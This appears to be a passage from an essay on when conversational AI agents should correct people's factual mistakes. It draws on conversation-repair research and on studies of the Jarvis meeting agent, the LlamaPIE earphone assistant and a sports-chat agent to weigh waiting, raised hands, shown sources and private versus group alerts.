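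How useful people found the warnings depended heavily on the subject. Warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters were rated helpful in 80% of 120 ratings, compared with 42% of 92 ratings for warnings that the AI was being presented as if it were human. This is consistent with setting a lower threshold for speaking when the stakes are high.

Fatigue makes even accurate alerts less worthwhile. Suppose an alert that is 90% likely to be right is worth 0.5B if the wearer reads it, and the buzz does 0.2B of harm. The net gain is 0.3B. If fatigue leads the wearer to read only 30% of alerts, the average benefit falls to 0.15B, but each buzz still does 0.2B of harm. The wearer would be better off without this alert, and may also miss the alert about nuts.

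One response is to limit alerts to the claims that matter most. Accuracy also matters. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) tested interventions against misinformation across social media platforms and found that the benefits disappeared when the interventions contained errors.

### Giving the speaker a chance

Even an alert that is almost certainly right can come too soon, because speakers often fix their own mistakes. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) analysed a large collection of recorded everyday talk and found that people corrected themselves far more often than others corrected them. "Preference" here means a pattern in how conversation is organised, not how people feel about being corrected.

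The pattern arises because speakers get the first chances to fix a mistake, in the middle of a sentence or in the short pause after it. Listeners nearly always wait until the sentence is over, and often slightly longer, which gives the speaker an extra moment to do so.

When listeners do step in, they usually point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, someone says it is about three o'clock. The other person asks what time it is, hears "three" again and says they thought it was earlier. The first speaker then corrects the time to two and apologises.

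Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they often phrase it as a guess or a joke. Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understood a remark well enough to correct it could have replied to it instead. Because the correction replaces that reply, speakers tend to hear it as disagreement. The main exception seems to be when adults talk to children, and perhaps to anyone still learning. A device that corrects adults all day may therefore make them feel they are being treated as learners.

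Listeners, on the other hand, often just point to a problem by saying something like "Who?" or "Huh?". *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* counted 2,053 such cases in 48.5 hours of conversation in several languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes. *Repair*, a review of the field, describes how they suspend the conversation until the speaker has dealt with the problem. People evidently accept many small interruptions when the speaker gets to supply the answer.

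This suggests that a wearer should turn an alert into a question, such as "Doesn't that one have nuts in it?" But most recorded repairs are of slips, half-remembered names and misheard words, where the speaker already knows what they meant to say. Someone who believes the chocolate contains no nuts will not correct the remark, however long the others wait. Waiting prevents needless corrections of slips but does little to correct mistaken beliefs.

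### How Jarvis decides to speak

Oh and colleagues built a waiting period into Jarvis, the meeting agent described in the previous section. Before the meeting, the software splits the shared document into numbered sentences. During the meeting, a language model called the monitor classifies each new remark. Jarvis does nothing if the remark is accurate, off topic or about something that the document doesn't answer. It notes the remark if someone misstates a fact, needs a fact that the document contains, or attributes to the document a claim it doesn't make. The monitor also identifies the sentences that resolve the issue.

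Meanwhile, the language model checks whether the participants have already fixed any problem that the monitor flagged earlier. Ordinary code confirms this by looking for the right answer in the last three turns. A gate, also ordinary code, then lets Jarvis speak only if the monitor has flagged the same problem twice, nobody has fixed it and Jarvis has not just dealt with it.

Jarvis then produces a correction of no more than 25 words, citing a sentence in the document. If it can't cite one, it stays silent. It waits for about two seconds of silence before speaking and stops if someone talks over it.

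In one example, a speaker says that the Amazon Kindle app received 207 reviews about accessibility, then remembers that it was 203, and Jarvis says nothing. In another, two people agree to work with a figure of 150 years, and Jarvis tells them that the figure in the document is 200 and cites the page.

For their first test of Jarvis, Oh and colleagues planted errors and unanswered questions in artificial discussions of 180 research papers. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases where the speakers resolved the problem themselves. It intervened on 77% of the uncorrected misstatements and 91% of the unanswered questions, and at least 95% of what it said in these two cases was correct or partly correct.

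Waiting made a large difference. When Oh and colleagues removed the gate and the check for self-correction, Jarvis stayed silent for only 16% of the mistakes that speakers went on to fix, and it usually spoke before they could fix them.

Waiting also caused some misses. Jarvis missed 166 of the 720 uncorrected misstatements, 44 of them because the gate was waiting for the problem to come up again and it never did. This would be a serious weakness at a dinner table, where someone may mention the chocolate only once before passing the plate. The number of turns to wait should depend on the stakes, as the threshold does.

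The live test ran over 14 Zoom sessions, each about one of two research papers. A member of the research team led every session and deliberately misstated facts. Jarvis acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors (62%), participants corrected another 10, and 22 went uncorrected. Jarvis did about as well on participants' accidental errors, acting on 19 of 32 (59%).

Of Jarvis's 164 interventions, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right and one was wrong. That accuracy is higher than any estimate for open conversation, but it doesn't measure whether anyone needed the information. In 21 cases, Jarvis repeated something that it or a participant had already said.

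The test is also far easier than everyday fact-checking. Jarvis checks what people say against one document that contains the answer and everyone accepts as the authority. It doesn't have to search the web, weigh conflicting sources or judge a claim about somebody's private life. The participants had read the paper and knew the leader would plant errors, so they were probably more tolerant of corrections than friends at lunch would be.

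### Raising a hand and showing the source

In some parts of each session, Jarvis displayed a raised hand in Zoom and spoke only after someone gave it permission. Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred an agent that speaks directly, and eight said that it depends. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less intrusive, participants rated the raised hand 4.70 and speaking directly 3.57.

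The usual wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds. In ten cases, someone had already given the right answer by the time Jarvis spoke. Jarvis's correction was then redundant, but a person had corrected the mistake, sometimes after reading the pending answer on the screen.

Support for showing evidence was stronger. When Jarvis spoke, the shared screen could jump to the cited page and highlight the passage, and 21 of the 23 participants preferred this. The average rating for trust in the answer rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of 5, and the number of participants who said they looked at the source rose from eight to 18. Every group experienced the features in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to Jarvis. Neither the more eager nor the more patient agent came out clearly ahead.

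*ProACT* (2026) proposes a similar standard for agents in group conversations. They should stay silent while a group is making progress or fixing its own problems, and keep any contribution short.

### A private cue or a correction for everyone

Jarvis speaks to the whole group, whereas Fact-Nudger tells only its wearer. The earphone assistant LlamaPIE also speaks only to its wearer, and it shows that a private cue need not disturb that person much. Chen and colleagues had 15 people memorise information for a few minutes and then answer questions about it in conversation. The participants got 37% right without help, 87% with LlamaPIE's whispers, and 89% when they could consult ChatGPT on a screen.

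Participants took 3.3 seconds to begin answering without help, 4.9 seconds with LlamaPIE's whispers and 13.4 seconds with ChatGPT on the screen. On a scale of 1 to 5 for disruptiveness, they rated LlamaPIE 2.4 and ChatGPT 4.73. Asking ChatGPT aloud was even worse, because the other person could hear the question.

LlamaPIE helped people remember things they had just read, which is easier to take in than news that a friend is wrong. The ratings also came from the people wearing the earphones, whose conversation partners may have noticed more. A watch is not fully private either, since its wearer has to look down at it. One participant in Gupta and colleagues' study suggested smart glasses for that reason, and another expected the device to create distrust between friends.

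Private and public corrections also differ in who benefits and who bears the cost.

| | Private alert to a listener | Private alert to the speaker | Correction for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns about the mistake? | The listener, and others if the listener mentions it | The speaker, and others if the speaker admits it | Everyone |
| Who might be embarrassed? | Nobody, unless the listener mentions it | The speaker, but only privately | The speaker, in front of everyone |
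| Who can contest the verdict? | Only the listener | The speaker | Everyone, including the speaker |

The last row is the best argument for group delivery. If one sister's watch wrongly shows that grapefruit is safe, the other sister, who knows about the medicine, can't object. She could see the same verdict on a shared screen and point to the patient leaflet. But if nobody at the table knows better, the mistake misleads them all.

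The threshold can account for these effects. Suppose a correction reaches four people instead of one, and wrong corrections still do four times as much harm as right ones do good. B and C both quadruple, so the threshold stays at 0.8. If every correction also embarrasses the speaker, and that does as much harm as a right correction does good for two people, the threshold rises to 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. If the group then catches half of the wrong corrections before they do any harm, it falls to 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83.

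Even in a friendly research meeting, one of Oh and colleagues' participants found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly about the paper. Six participants would not want Jarvis in private conversations with family or friends, and nine would not want it in formal or high-stakes settings such as presentations and interviews. The researchers expect the embarrassment to grow with differences in status. A raised hand lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment, but it also shows everyone that somebody has probably made a mistake.

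Groups may welcome information more readily than correction. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that joined text chats between four or five baseball fans and offered facts from the web. The agent decided when to speak by weighing how urgently the group needed a fact against how recently the agent had last spoken.

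When the agent was present, groups made 25% less error in predicting which team would win and by how much. Their predictions of total runs did not improve. People sent as many messages with the agent as without it, so it didn't noticeably crowd them out. The company that makes the chat platform led the study, and a typed message is easier to ignore than a voice.

A private alert to the speaker is closest to how people already handle mistakes, because it points to the problem and lets the speaker fix it. It could work well for a parent helping with homework, but less well for a salesperson who gains from the mistake. In a contract negotiation, both sides have reason to want the clause on a shared screen, where either can dispute its meaning.

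The device could also try these options in order, alerting the speaker first and the group only if the speaker doesn't correct the mistake. That would work only if the speaker also wore a device and there was enough time for the steps. If a child with a nut allergy is already reaching for the chocolate, the device should immediately speak to everyone.
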